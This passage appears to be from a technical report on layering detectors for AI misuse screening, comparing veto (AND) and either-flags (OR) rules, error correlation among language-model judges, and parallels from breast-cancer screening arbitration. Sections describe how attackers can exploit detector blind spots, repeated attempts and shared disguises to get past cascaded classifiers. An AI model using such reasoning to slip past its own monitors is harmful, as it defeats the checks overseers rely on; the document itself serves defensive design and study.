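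The operator therefore has to choose the thresholds together. A single detector's possible settings form a curve. For tests in sequence, *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of a sequence of tests* replaces the curve with a surface that covers every combination of thresholds. According to Fanshawe's review, searching these combinations can find settings that meet a target, but only if the analyst knows how the second test performs on the cases the first one sends it.

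### Anthropic's 2025 study of cheap monitors

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues published an early test of this idea on AI safeguards, using prompts about biological weapons. They wanted to reduce the cost of screening, because using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to screen the traffic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the computing bill. Their experiments used models from the Claude 3 generation, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

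The team trained its classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. For the second stage it always used the largest model, retrained as a dedicated classifier. For the first stage it compared three kinds of cheap monitor:

- probes on the activations of the guarded model
- a copy of that model with only its last layer retrained
- smaller language models.

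The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system.

The study calculated the cost of a pair as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + *f* × cost of stage 2,

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. This is simply the first stage's false-alarm rate. The formula ignores harmful prompts because they make up a negligible part of real traffic. Loosening the first threshold therefore raises the bill almost in proportion to the extra false alarms.

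Anthropic did not disclose its real costs. It used illustrative ones, in which the best probe costs 0.1% as much as the largest model and the retrained layer costs 4.25% as much. If the first stage sends 5% of harmless prompts to the largest model, the pair costs 5.1% as much as running that model on every prompt when the probe goes first, and 9.25% when the retrained layer does. To keep the total under 5%, the retrained layer could send on only 0.75% of harmless prompts, while the probe could send on 4.9%. The probe was the best first stage below that limit, although the retrained layer was the more accurate classifier. With either one as the first stage, the pair cost less than a tenth as much as the largest model alone and performed about as well.

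The pair's slight advantage over the large classifier at low first thresholds is consistent with the proof, because the study scored each system on its sensitivity across false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, not at one fixed threshold. Suppose the large classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and an independent first stage passes on 99% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones. The pair then catches 89.1% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. Raising the large classifier's own threshold enough to reach 0.2% would probably lower its sensitivity by more than 0.9 percentage points. Cunningham's team give essentially this explanation, which depends on the two stages making different mistakes.

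When the first stage's threshold was high, the pair could perform worse than the first stage alone. The pair could catch only what the first stage flagged, and the large classifier could miss some of that too. A first stage used alone doesn't have this fixed limit, because its threshold can be adjusted for each false-alarm rate. The team suggested including the first stage's score in the final decision, which Anthropic later did in Constitutional Classifiers++.

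The study's main caveat is that attackers may adapt. The people who wrote its 2,500 attack prompts were attacking other models and knew nothing about these classifiers. The team warned that even a slightly weaker first stage could give an attacker a large advantage if attacks on it are easier to find, and that probes might be especially exposed because they sit inside the model under attack. This matters more under AND, where an attacker only has to fool one stage. If a new jailbreak cuts A's sensitivity from 95% to 50%, the sensitivity of the pair in the running example falls from 85.5% to 45%, even if B is unchanged. Under OR, the pair would still catch 95%.

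Kramár and colleagues returned to the design in 2026 with a probe and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their cascade uses the three-way sorting that Cunningham's team had suggested, so only prompts with inconclusive probe scores go to the language model. One version had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide and most of the settings overlapped. The team also report that a cascade can use the language model on less than 10% of prompts and still miss fewer attacks than the language model does alone. This is possible because a high enough probe score flags a prompt on its own. In a pure AND chain, both stages must flag a prompt, so the chain misses every attack that its second stage would miss.

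## When the stages make the same mistakes

Multiplying the sensitivities of two stages gives the right answer only if their errors are independent. Detectors trained on similar examples tend to miss the same things, so the product is usually wrong for real pairs. When two stages share their misses, an OR system catches less harm than it would if their errors were independent, and an AND system catches more.

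### The covariance of two stages

Fanshawe and colleagues give the general formula. For stages with sensitivities *a*₁ and *a*₂,

share of harmful exchanges that both flag = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + cov.

The last term is the covariance of the two verdicts on harmful exchanges. It is zero if the verdicts are independent, positive if the stages tend to miss the same exchanges, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

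The limits on AND described earlier also limit the covariance. The share that both stages flag can't exceed the lower sensitivity or fall below *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1 (or zero, if that sum is negative). Subtracting *a*₁ × *a*₂ from each limit gives

−(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) ≤ cov ≤ *a*₂ (1 − *a*₁),

where stage 1 is the more sensitive of the two.

Suppose the first stage, A, flags 90% of harmful exchanges and the second, B, flags 80%. Both are weaker than the stages in the running example, to keep the numbers round.

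| Out of 100 harmful exchanges | Misses overlap fully (cov = 0.08) | Independent (cov = 0) | Misses never overlap (cov = −0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| Only A flags | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Only B flags | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **AND catches** | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| **OR catches** | 90 | 98 | 100 |

The last two rows add up to 170 in every column, which is the 90 flags from A plus the 80 from B. The overlap doesn't change this total, because an exchange that both stages flag counts once under AND and once under OR, while an exchange that only one stage flags counts once, under OR. Since the total is fixed, each additional shared miss adds one exchange to the AND count and removes one from the OR count.

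Full overlap occurs in practice. Fanshawe's team analyzed records of 1,309 adults with symptoms who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten had cancer. The first test found nine of them and the second found eight, all among those nine, which matches the left-hand column of the table. Someone who knew only the first test's results and assumed independence would have predicted 99% sensitivity for two tests under OR. The measured sensitivity was 90%, because both tests missed the same cancer. With only ten cancers, this estimate is very rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

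If nobody has measured the covariance, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend recalculating the result across the full range of values the covariance can take. The resulting range for combined sensitivity is fairly narrow. Under either rule, its width equals the miss rate of the more sensitive stage, which is 10 percentage points here and 5 in the running example.

### Diverse detectors under a veto

The usual advice for layered defenses is to combine detectors that work in different ways, which suits an OR system. In the right-hand column of the table, the two detectors have no misses in common, so together they catch everything. With a veto, the same pair does worse than either of the other two pairs, because B cancels all 20 flags that only A raised.

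Suppose someone uses coded language to ask for help with a weapon. A probe might flag the request from the model's activations even though the text looks innocent. If the next stage is a text-only classifier with a veto, it will probably clear the request. The veto is therefore most likely to cancel the detections the operator added the probe to make.

B's conditional sensitivity, the share of A's correct flags that B confirms, equals *a*₂ + cov / *a*₁. It is 89%, 80% and 78% in the three columns. B's sensitivity on all harmful exchanges is 80% in all three, so an engineer who tested B only on its own could not distinguish the three cases.

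### Shared false alarms

The covariance between the two stages' flags has a separate value for harmless exchanges. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the stages' false-alarm rates and cov is this covariance, both stages flag a share *f*₁ × *f*₂ + cov of the harmless exchanges. Operators add a veto to remove A's false alarms, but it can remove only the ones that B doesn't repeat.

In the running example, if A and B make errors independently, about 500 of A's 9,999 false flags remain after B's veto. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from zero to 9,999. At 9,999, the veto removes no false flags, but B still cancels at least 5 of A's 95 correct flags because it catches only 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

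Covariances are hard to compare across detectors, so most studies report a correlation instead. For two yes-or-no verdicts with rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, it is

correlation = cov / √(*r*₁ (1 − *r*₁) *r*₂ (1 − *r*₂)).

The next table applies the same correlation to harmful and to harmless exchanges in the running example.

| Correlation | Harms missed out of 100 | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
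|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 | 500 | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | 13.8 | 2,670 | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 12.5 | 7,000 | 1.2% |
| A alone | 5 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

With a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, the system catches fewer than one more harmful exchange in a hundred than it would if the stages' errors were independent, but it raises more than five times as many false flags. Independent false alarms would almost never coincide, so even a slight tendency to coincide produces far more shared false alarms than multiplying the two stages' rates predicts. Assuming independence therefore gives a fairly safe estimate of how much harm a veto lets through, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of how many false flags the veto removes.

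The stool tests show the same thing with real patients. Among the 1,299 people without cancer, the first test was positive for 129 and the second for 111. If those errors were independent, about 11 people would have tested positive twice, but 63 did. Requiring two positives would have cut the first test's false alarms by about half, instead of the nine-tenths expected from independent errors, and would have missed one of the nine cancers that the first test found.

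A veto can even lower precision. When GLM-4 checked the web scanner's cross-site scripting findings, every one it dismissed was real, so the share of correct findings fell from 80% to 76%. The sample is tiny, but in any sample, precision rises only if B confirms a larger share of A's correct flags than of its false ones.

A veto therefore works best when the second stage agrees with the first on harmful exchanges and disagrees with it on harmless ones. A system that blocks an exchange when either stage flags it needs the reverse. Advice to make the layers "diverse" is incomplete unless it specifies which exchanges they should differ on.

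### Why separately built detectors fail together

Two teams working independently can still build detectors that miss the same attacks. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why for a related problem. In the systems it studied, several teams separately write a program for the same task and the computer goes by majority vote, in the hope that the programs will rarely fail on the same input.

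Their model gives each input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. For a safety system, θ(*x*) is the chance that a detector drawn at random from those that engineers might build misses the harmful exchange *x*. Two detectors built independently both miss that particular exchange with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all harmful exchanges gives

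share that both miss = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The second can't be negative, so on average two such detectors share at least as many misses as independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which is unlikely for real inputs.

Suppose two detectors each have a 1% chance of missing any exchange in the easier half of harmful exchanges and a 19% chance in the harder half, and their misses are independent within each half. Each detector misses 10% on average, so if their misses were independent overall, both would miss the same exchange 1% of the time. They actually do so 1.81% of the time, the average of 0.01² and 0.19². If the first detector has missed an exchange, the odds are 19 to 1 that the exchange comes from the harder half. The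 second detector then has an 18.1% chance of missing it, up from 10%, even though the correlation between the detectors' misses is only 0.09.

The gap widens as stages are added. With three such detectors, 0.34% of harmful exchanges get past all of them, more than three times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. After the first few stages, almost all the harmful exchanges still undetected come from the hard half, and each new stage misses 19% of those.

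The gap is much larger when errors cluster on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program's failures fall within the same 1% of inputs. The average program fails on 0.58% of all inputs, and two programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently.

False alarms probably cluster this way, because most harmless exchanges look nothing like an attack. Suppose 2% of harmless traffic resembles an attack, as the student's question about Equifax does, and each of two detectors flags half of that traffic and nothing else. Each then has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If their errors were independent across all harmless traffic, a million exchanges would leave about 100 false flags under AND. Because both detectors err only on the same 2%, they would leave about 5,000. These figures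 are invented, but the Gemini probe's false-alarm rate was almost ten times as high on harmless security questions as on ordinary coding prompts.

### Detectors built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same pool of methods and habits. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let each method have its own pattern of difficulty. For methods A and B,

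share that both miss = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

This covariance can be negative, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. Joint failures can then be rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently. A variation on the earlier example shows the effect on a veto. The two halves are the same, but the half that is hard for A is now easy for B, and vice versa. Each detector still misses 10% on average.

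| Two detectors that each miss 10% | OR misses | AND misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same half is hard for both | 1.81% | 18.19% |
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Opposite halves are hard | 0.19% | 19.81% |

The opposite pair is almost ten times better than the matched pair under OR, and slightly worse under AND.

Negative covariance is hard to find. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller calculated a negative value from an experiment with deliberately planted errors and a positive value from one with programs written in the ordinary way. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. They still expect different methods to help a two-program system of the OR type if the methods are equally reliable, because two patterns of difficulty are unlikely to match perfectly. If the second method is much less reliable, the pair can be less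 reliable than two programs built by the better method, even when the two methods are very different.

The benefit also doesn't always extend to majority rules. A system that needs two correct programs out of three can do worse with three different methods than with one. This weakens the case for the two-of-three rule, whose excellent figures depended on independent errors.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written programs on a million cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood's team conclude that such averages can guide an early design decision but can't establish how reliable a particular system is, so engineers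 have to measure the system they have built.

There is even more reason to expect shared errors from language models, because developers train them on much of the same text and often use similar methods. Two stages may also work from the same incomplete evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiers that re-derived an agent's wrong decision from the same inputs. A single fault, such as an outage at a shared provider, can also disable several stages at once, which is a separate problem from shared errors of judgment.

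### Measured dependence among language models

Three studies have measured how much language models' errors overlap when the models answer questions, classify sentences or choose the better of two answers. They show that dependence between models' errors is common and sometimes strong, but none had models flag harmful requests, so they don't give a figure for a safety system. Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers++, which looked at the correlation between a probe and a classifier, is closer to a live safeguard.

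*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the largest sample, comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models on the first leaderboard both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

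That measure doesn't transfer to a flag-or-clear decision. Two stages that both misjudge a harmful exchange must give the same wrong verdict, because the only wrong verdict is to clear it. A safety engineer needs to know how often both stages are wrong, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate in general judging. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

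A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes. For *n* judges with average correlation ρ,

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) ρ).

The result is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally uncertain. For Kohli's nine judges, it is 2.18. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

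All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of those errors may reflect doubtful labels, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But two further sets of sentence tasks gave similar results, 2.35 and 2.48 votes.

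Kohli also tested whether hard items could explain the shared errors. Sorting the items by how much people disagreed about them accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because their model defines difficulty by how often the programs fail, and people may find different items hard. If so, an operator can't reliably identify the inputs that several models will fail on by asking which ones people find hard.

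The most recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), had newer models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. The main panel of ten judges consisted of five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each given two kinds of prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Hossain et al. warn that this number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

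Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. On a collection of answers to safety-related prompts, the correlation was 0.60 and average accuracy fell to 71%. This is the study's closest test to safety detection, though the models chose between two answers rather than deciding whether to flag one.

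Using a different company's model as the second stage may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. That independence would be useful in an OR system, but the small models chose correctly only 66% of the time. A weak second stage with a veto would cancel many correct flags because it would often be wrong where the first stage was right.

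These correlations don't apply directly to the running example, because they pool all kinds of error, while the effect of a veto depends on misses and false alarms separately. A correlation of 0.56 between A's and B's false alarms is also impossible, because with false alarm rates of 1% and 5%, the highest possible correlation is 0.44.

### A cascade for scoring attacks

*Agentic Security* is about safety detection, but its figures come from a mathematical model rather than an experiment. It considers how to score the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. A simple scorer decides whether each attack succeeded, and a language model then judges the attacks the scorer counted as successes. The scorer has a sensitivity of 90%. Its false-alarm rate is 30%, mainly because refusals often quote the harmful phrase it searches for. The judge has a sensitivity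 of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The calculation assumes that 5% of attacks succeed.

Out of 1,000 attacks, 50 succeed. The first scorer correctly flags 45 of those but also flags 285 failed attacks, a precision of 0.14. If the errors are independent, the judge keeps about 38 of the correct flags and 29 of the false ones, which raises precision to 0.57. The same rates imply that recall falls from 0.90 to 0.765, because the judge cancels about 7 correct flags. It also cancels about 256 false alarms, so the trade looks good for a team that has to check every reported success by hand.

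The benefit depends heavily on the false alarms being independent. If the judge automatically repeats half of the scorer's false alarms and assesses the other half independently, precision reaches only 0.20. If it repeats all 285 and still cancels 15% of the correct flags, precision drops to 0.12, lower than with no judge, and recall is still 0.765. The paper concludes that two prompts to the same model amount to one slower detector. It recommends a judge from another provider, a judge that uses a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule that checks something the first model can't fake. Using another provider is the least convincing of these suggestions, because Hossain's team found correlations between providers.

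### Attackers choose the inputs

Every correlation in these studies is an average over a particular collection of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers can't use a program's test results in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because the inputs will differ. The same problem arises when an attacker changes the inputs on purpose.

The two detectors described earlier miss half of the harmful exchanges 1% of the time and the other half 19% of the time. An attacker who discovers which half is harder to detect will send only exchanges from that half. The share that gets through an OR system then rises from 1.81% to 3.61%, and the share that gets through an AND system rises from 18.19% to 34.39%. The correlation between the detectors falls from 0.09 to zero because every exchange they receive is now equally hard, so an operator who watched only the correlation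 would wrongly conclude that the defense had improved.

The choice of rule matters more when each detector has blind spots, meaning kinds of harmful exchange that it almost always misses. An attacker can get past an AND system with anything in either detector's blind spots, but can get past an OR system only with something in both. Suppose A's blind spots cover 3% of harmful exchanges and B's cover a different 4%. The AND system then has blind spots covering 7% of harmful exchanges, and the OR system has none. If A's blind spots all lie within B's, the AND system's cover 4% and the OR system's cover 3%.

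On ordinary traffic, a blind spot that covers 1% of harmful exchanges adds at most one percentage point to the miss rate, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Repeated attempts widen the difference between AND and OR. If two stages each miss 10% of attacks independently, a single attempt gets through 19% of the time under AND and 1% under OR. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88% under AND and about 10% under OR. An operator can lower both figures by suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts.

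An OR system protects less if the same disguise works on both detectors. Suppose an attack cuts each detector's sensitivity to 50%. Depending on how their misses overlap, an OR system catches between 50% and 100% of these attacks, and an AND system catches between 0% and 50%. The two rates still add up to 100%, the sum of the sensitivities, so the formula holds for whatever inputs the attacker sends. But the operator has to use the sensitivities and covariance for those inputs, which tests on ordinary traffic don't provide.

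Some attackers try to make the system block harmless work, for example by planting alarming text in a document that someone else's AI agent will read. The asymmetry is reversed for these attackers, who need to set off only one detector under OR but both under AND.

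## When a later clearance should cancel a flag

Operators usually defend letting a later stage cancel a flag on the grounds that the later stage is more accurate. A large model or an experienced reviewer generally makes fewer mistakes than a lightweight detector, and medicine has similar examples. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted an AI tool in 86 instances and were right in 76.

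In 52 of those 76 disagreements, though, there was no flag to veto, because the tool had missed a fracture that the radiologists saw. The radiologists rejected only 27 flags, of which 24 were false alarms and 3 were real fractures. Removing eight false alarms for each real fracture dismissed may be a good trade, but the radiologists' accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether it is.

The argument from accuracy depends on four assumptions:

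- The later stage is more accurate on the cases that the earlier stage flags, and not just on average.
- It can see the evidence behind the flag.
- It judges each case separately.
- A miss costs no more than a false alarm.

### The break-even cost of a miss

Suppose A flags an exchange and B clears it. Let *q* be the probability that the exchange is harmful, given both verdicts, and let *R* be the cost of a miss measured in false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, *R* is 200. Canceling the flag costs *qR* on average, and upholding it costs 1 − *q*. Canceling is therefore right when

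*R* < (1 − *q*) / *q*.

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms that B removes for each real harm it lets through. A veto is worth having if one miss is less bad than that many false alarms.

The likelihood ratio of "flagged, then cleared" shows where the number comes from. As before, *a* and *f* are A's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and *c* is B's conditional sensitivity. Let *g* be the share of A's false alarms that B also flags. Then the likelihood ratio is

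*L* = *a* (1 − *c*) / (*f* (1 − *g*)),

and with prevalence *p*, canceling is right when

*R* < (1 − *p*) / (*p L*).

In the running example, if the errors are independent, *L* is (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.95) = 10. As calculated earlier, about 1 canceled flag in 1,000 is real, so canceling is right only if a miss is less than about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

In the running example, the weights that Kramár and colleagues put on their detectors' errors give almost exactly that figure. An operator who adopted those weights would have no reason to favor either keeping B's veto or removing it.

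Because *L* is above 1, B's clearance weakens A's warning without erasing it. Canceling the flag can still be reasonable because harm was very unlikely to begin with.

B has more misses and more false alarms than A here, so a veto can be justified even when the later stage is less accurate. A more accurate later stage doesn't always justify one. With a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, B would be better than A on both measures, but canceling A's flag would still be wrong if a miss were more than about 10,500 times as harmful as a false alarm.

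Repeating the same calculation for all four pairs of verdicts gives the best rule at every cost. The calculation uses B's original rates and ignores the expense of running B.

| One miss costs as much as | Best rule |
|---|---|
| fewer than 6 false alarms | Block nothing |
| 6 to 1,000 | AND, so B can cancel A's flags |
| 1,000 to 11,000 | A decides alone |
| 11,000 to 1.9 million | OR |
| more than 1.9 million | Block everything |

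Between 1,000 and 11,000, the operator should ignore B. Its clearances aren't strong enough to cancel A's flags, and its flags aren't strong enough to justify blocking an exchange that A has cleared.

The break-even point falls quickly as harm becomes more common. With the same two stages, it is about 67 false alarms if 0.15% of exchanges are harmful, but just over one at 8%, the *PreAct-Bench* figure for malicious queries of all kinds. An operator who copies a veto from a system that looks for very rare harms to one that looks for common ones could easily lose more from missed harms than they gain from fewer false alarms, even if both stages perform as well as before.

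The strength of the flag also matters. Suppose A gives an exchange a score that is 1,000 times as likely for a harmful exchange as for a harmless one. After B clears it, the odds of harm are still about 1 to 95, so B's clearance may not be enough to cancel this flag, even if it would be enough to cancel an ordinary one.

### Accuracy on flagged cases

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a second stage because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the running example, 9,999 of A's 10,094 flags are false. A second stage that cleared every flag would therefore be right 99.1% of the time, while B is right 95.0% of the time. An operator who chose by accuracy would replace B with the stage that always clears.

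A stage's rates on flagged cases can also differ from its average rates. If B confirms only 75% of A's correct flags and repeats 20% of its false ones, *L* rises from 10 to about 30, and the break-even cost drops from 1,000 false alarms to about 340.

People's error rates depend on the mix of cases they are given. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists examined 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Routine screening, where cancer is rare, had caught 61% of the cancers in these mammograms and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. The radiologists in the study caught 81% but correctly cleared only 67%. An operator who tests reviewers on a set that is half harmful may therefore overestimate how much harmful content they will catch in a queue where fewer than 1 flag in 100 is real.

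Expert judgment can lower a good detector's sensitivity. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* studied radiologists who could accept or reject an AI tool's findings in 959 injured patients. The tool alone found 93.5% of fractures, and the radiologists using it found 90.0%. They missed 57 fractures the tool had found and added 37 it had missed. The published counts imply that the radiologists also removed all 31 of the tool's false alarms but made 19 of their own.

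Even senior radiologists can be wrong about most of the AI flags they reject. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants cleared a mammogram that an AI system had flagged as cancer in 236 readings, and the flag was correct in 157 of them. Cancers made up at least a tenth of all the consultants' readings, far more than in routine screening, where false flags would greatly outnumber real ones.

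### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening provides a large test of a veto, and the outcomes are known. In Britain's National Health Service, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, an arbitration panel decides. Some centers also send the panel every case that both readers want to recall.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. Using old mammograms from two London centers, they had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases. For comparison, the readers also arbitrated cases from the original two-human process. The analysis covered 45,602 women, 723 of whom received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram.

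Before arbitration, a recall by either reader counted as a flag, which is an OR rule. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 403 (55.7%) | 473 (65.4%) |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 347 (48.0%) | 356 (49.2%) |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
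| False alarms removed per cancer lost | about 42 | about 33 |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the process doesn't recall. Sensitivity looks low because the 723 cancers include many that nobody found at the time. Some were interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screenings, and others were found at the next screening three years later.

Before arbitration, the pair that included the AI had flagged 70 more cancers than the two human readers. Arbitration cut that lead to 9, which is small enough to be chance, but it also removed the extra false alarms.

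Most of the loss was in cancers that the original screening had missed. With the AI, sensitivity for interval cancers fell from 32.4% to 8.8%, and for next-round cancers from 34.0% to 8.1%. For cancers that the original screening had found, it fell only from 99.1% to 92.3%. The AI's early warnings might have made it more useful than a second human reader, but the panels canceled most of them.

The panels overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI: 13 cancers that the original screening had found, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. They also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer, or about 25 unnecessary recalls for each correct one. If missing one of these cancers is worse than about 25 unnecessary recalls, the panels should have upheld the AI's recalls.

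Warren and colleagues say the 93 mistakes need to be weighed against the 2,307 correct decisions, but they don't assign a value to either. They judge that the panels did a very good job, since only about 1 in 15 of the cases the panels reviewed involved cancer.

When the AI recalls a woman and the panel overrules it, the likelihood ratio for cancer is about 2.5. A woman in this group had a 1 in 26 chance of a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, compared with 1 in 63 for all women in the study.

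A much larger study of screening by people found a similar remaining risk. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway's program. Radiologists flagged 30,242 of their mammograms, then dismissed them at a consensus meeting. Within two years, 117 of those women had an interval cancer, and their odds of having one were 2.4 times as high as for women neither radiologist had flagged. Women who were recalled and found healthy still had odds 1.8 times as high. The original flag therefore still held some information about risk after the meeting or the extra tests.

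The radiologists at the Norwegian meetings may still have been right to dismiss those cases. They dismissed about 257 mammograms for each one that preceded an interval cancer, or about 76 if cancers found in the next screening round are also counted. Radiology Business reported that radiologists at consensus meetings in Ireland's program missed just eight interval cancers over five years.

Simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) describes a screening unit in Plymouth that began sending nearly all first-time recalls to a consensus meeting. The recall rate fell from 12.4% to 8.4%, and cancer detection rose from 6.2 to 13.8 per 1,000 women. A veto can't raise detection if the readers keep their thresholds fixed, so something else must have changed, such as the women or the readers.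 That change could also have hidden cancers lost to the veto.

### What the deciding stage can see

In Warren's study, the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but didn't show the panel how confident it was or explain why an area looked suspicious. However, the panel could compare the mammogram with the woman's previous one, which the AI doesn't analyze.

The earlier images may have contributed to the mistakes. They were available for 75% of the 93 wrongly overruled cases, compared with 51% of all AI cases that went to arbitration. Warren's team suggest that readers may have dismissed some warnings because the breast looked unchanged, or because they knew the AI hadn't seen the earlier images. In a later survey, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable for women with earlier images.

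Additional evidence can justify a veto if it explains what triggered the flag. For example, a reviewer who sees that a suspicious command came from the company's own security test has a good reason to clear it. If the reviewer can't see what the detector saw, a clearance may mean only that the remaining evidence looks harmless. In that case, B's conditional sensitivity falls and *L* rises.

Reviewers may also give a flag less weight because of who raised it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes Karin Dembrower's Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women. A consensus meeting recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by the radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI. Per 1,000 flags, the AI's led to about 10 detected cancers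 and the radiologist's to about 5, even though the meeting dismissed a larger share of the AI's.

These figures suggest, but don't prove, that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence from the AI. Proving it would require comparing borderline cases, and these figures are averages over all recalled women. Dembrower's team also note that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Judging whether the meeting was too strict would require knowing how many of the dismissed women had cancer.

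### Alarms that are right for the wrong reason

A detector can flag a harmful case because of something harmless in it. Suppose a classifier flags a message because a film title in it contains the word "bomb", but the danger is a coded question about a chemical. The flag is correct, but a reviewer who checks only the film title will clear the message.

This may have happened often in Warren's study. For 84 of the 93 wrongly overruled cases, experts had recorded where the cancer was.

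| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, in at least one view, and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

So in 36 cases, the panel could have checked every box carefully and correctly found no cancer in any of them. The cases also averaged 1.27 misplaced boxes per woman, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Even when one box was in the right place, the others may have made the AI look unreliable.

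Some correct flags are lucky. A detector that flags 1% of harmless exchanges more or less at random will also flag about 1% of harmful ones at random. In the running example, that would account for only about one of A's 95 correct flags. Luck matters much more for a detector that catches few harmful exchanges, because random hits make up a larger share of its correct flags.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same AI on 115,973 women in a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which helps to estimate how often this happens. The AI flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer and 5.7% of the women who stayed free of cancer. If it also flagged 5.7% of the women with later cancers by chance, chance would explain nearly a quarter of its early warnings.

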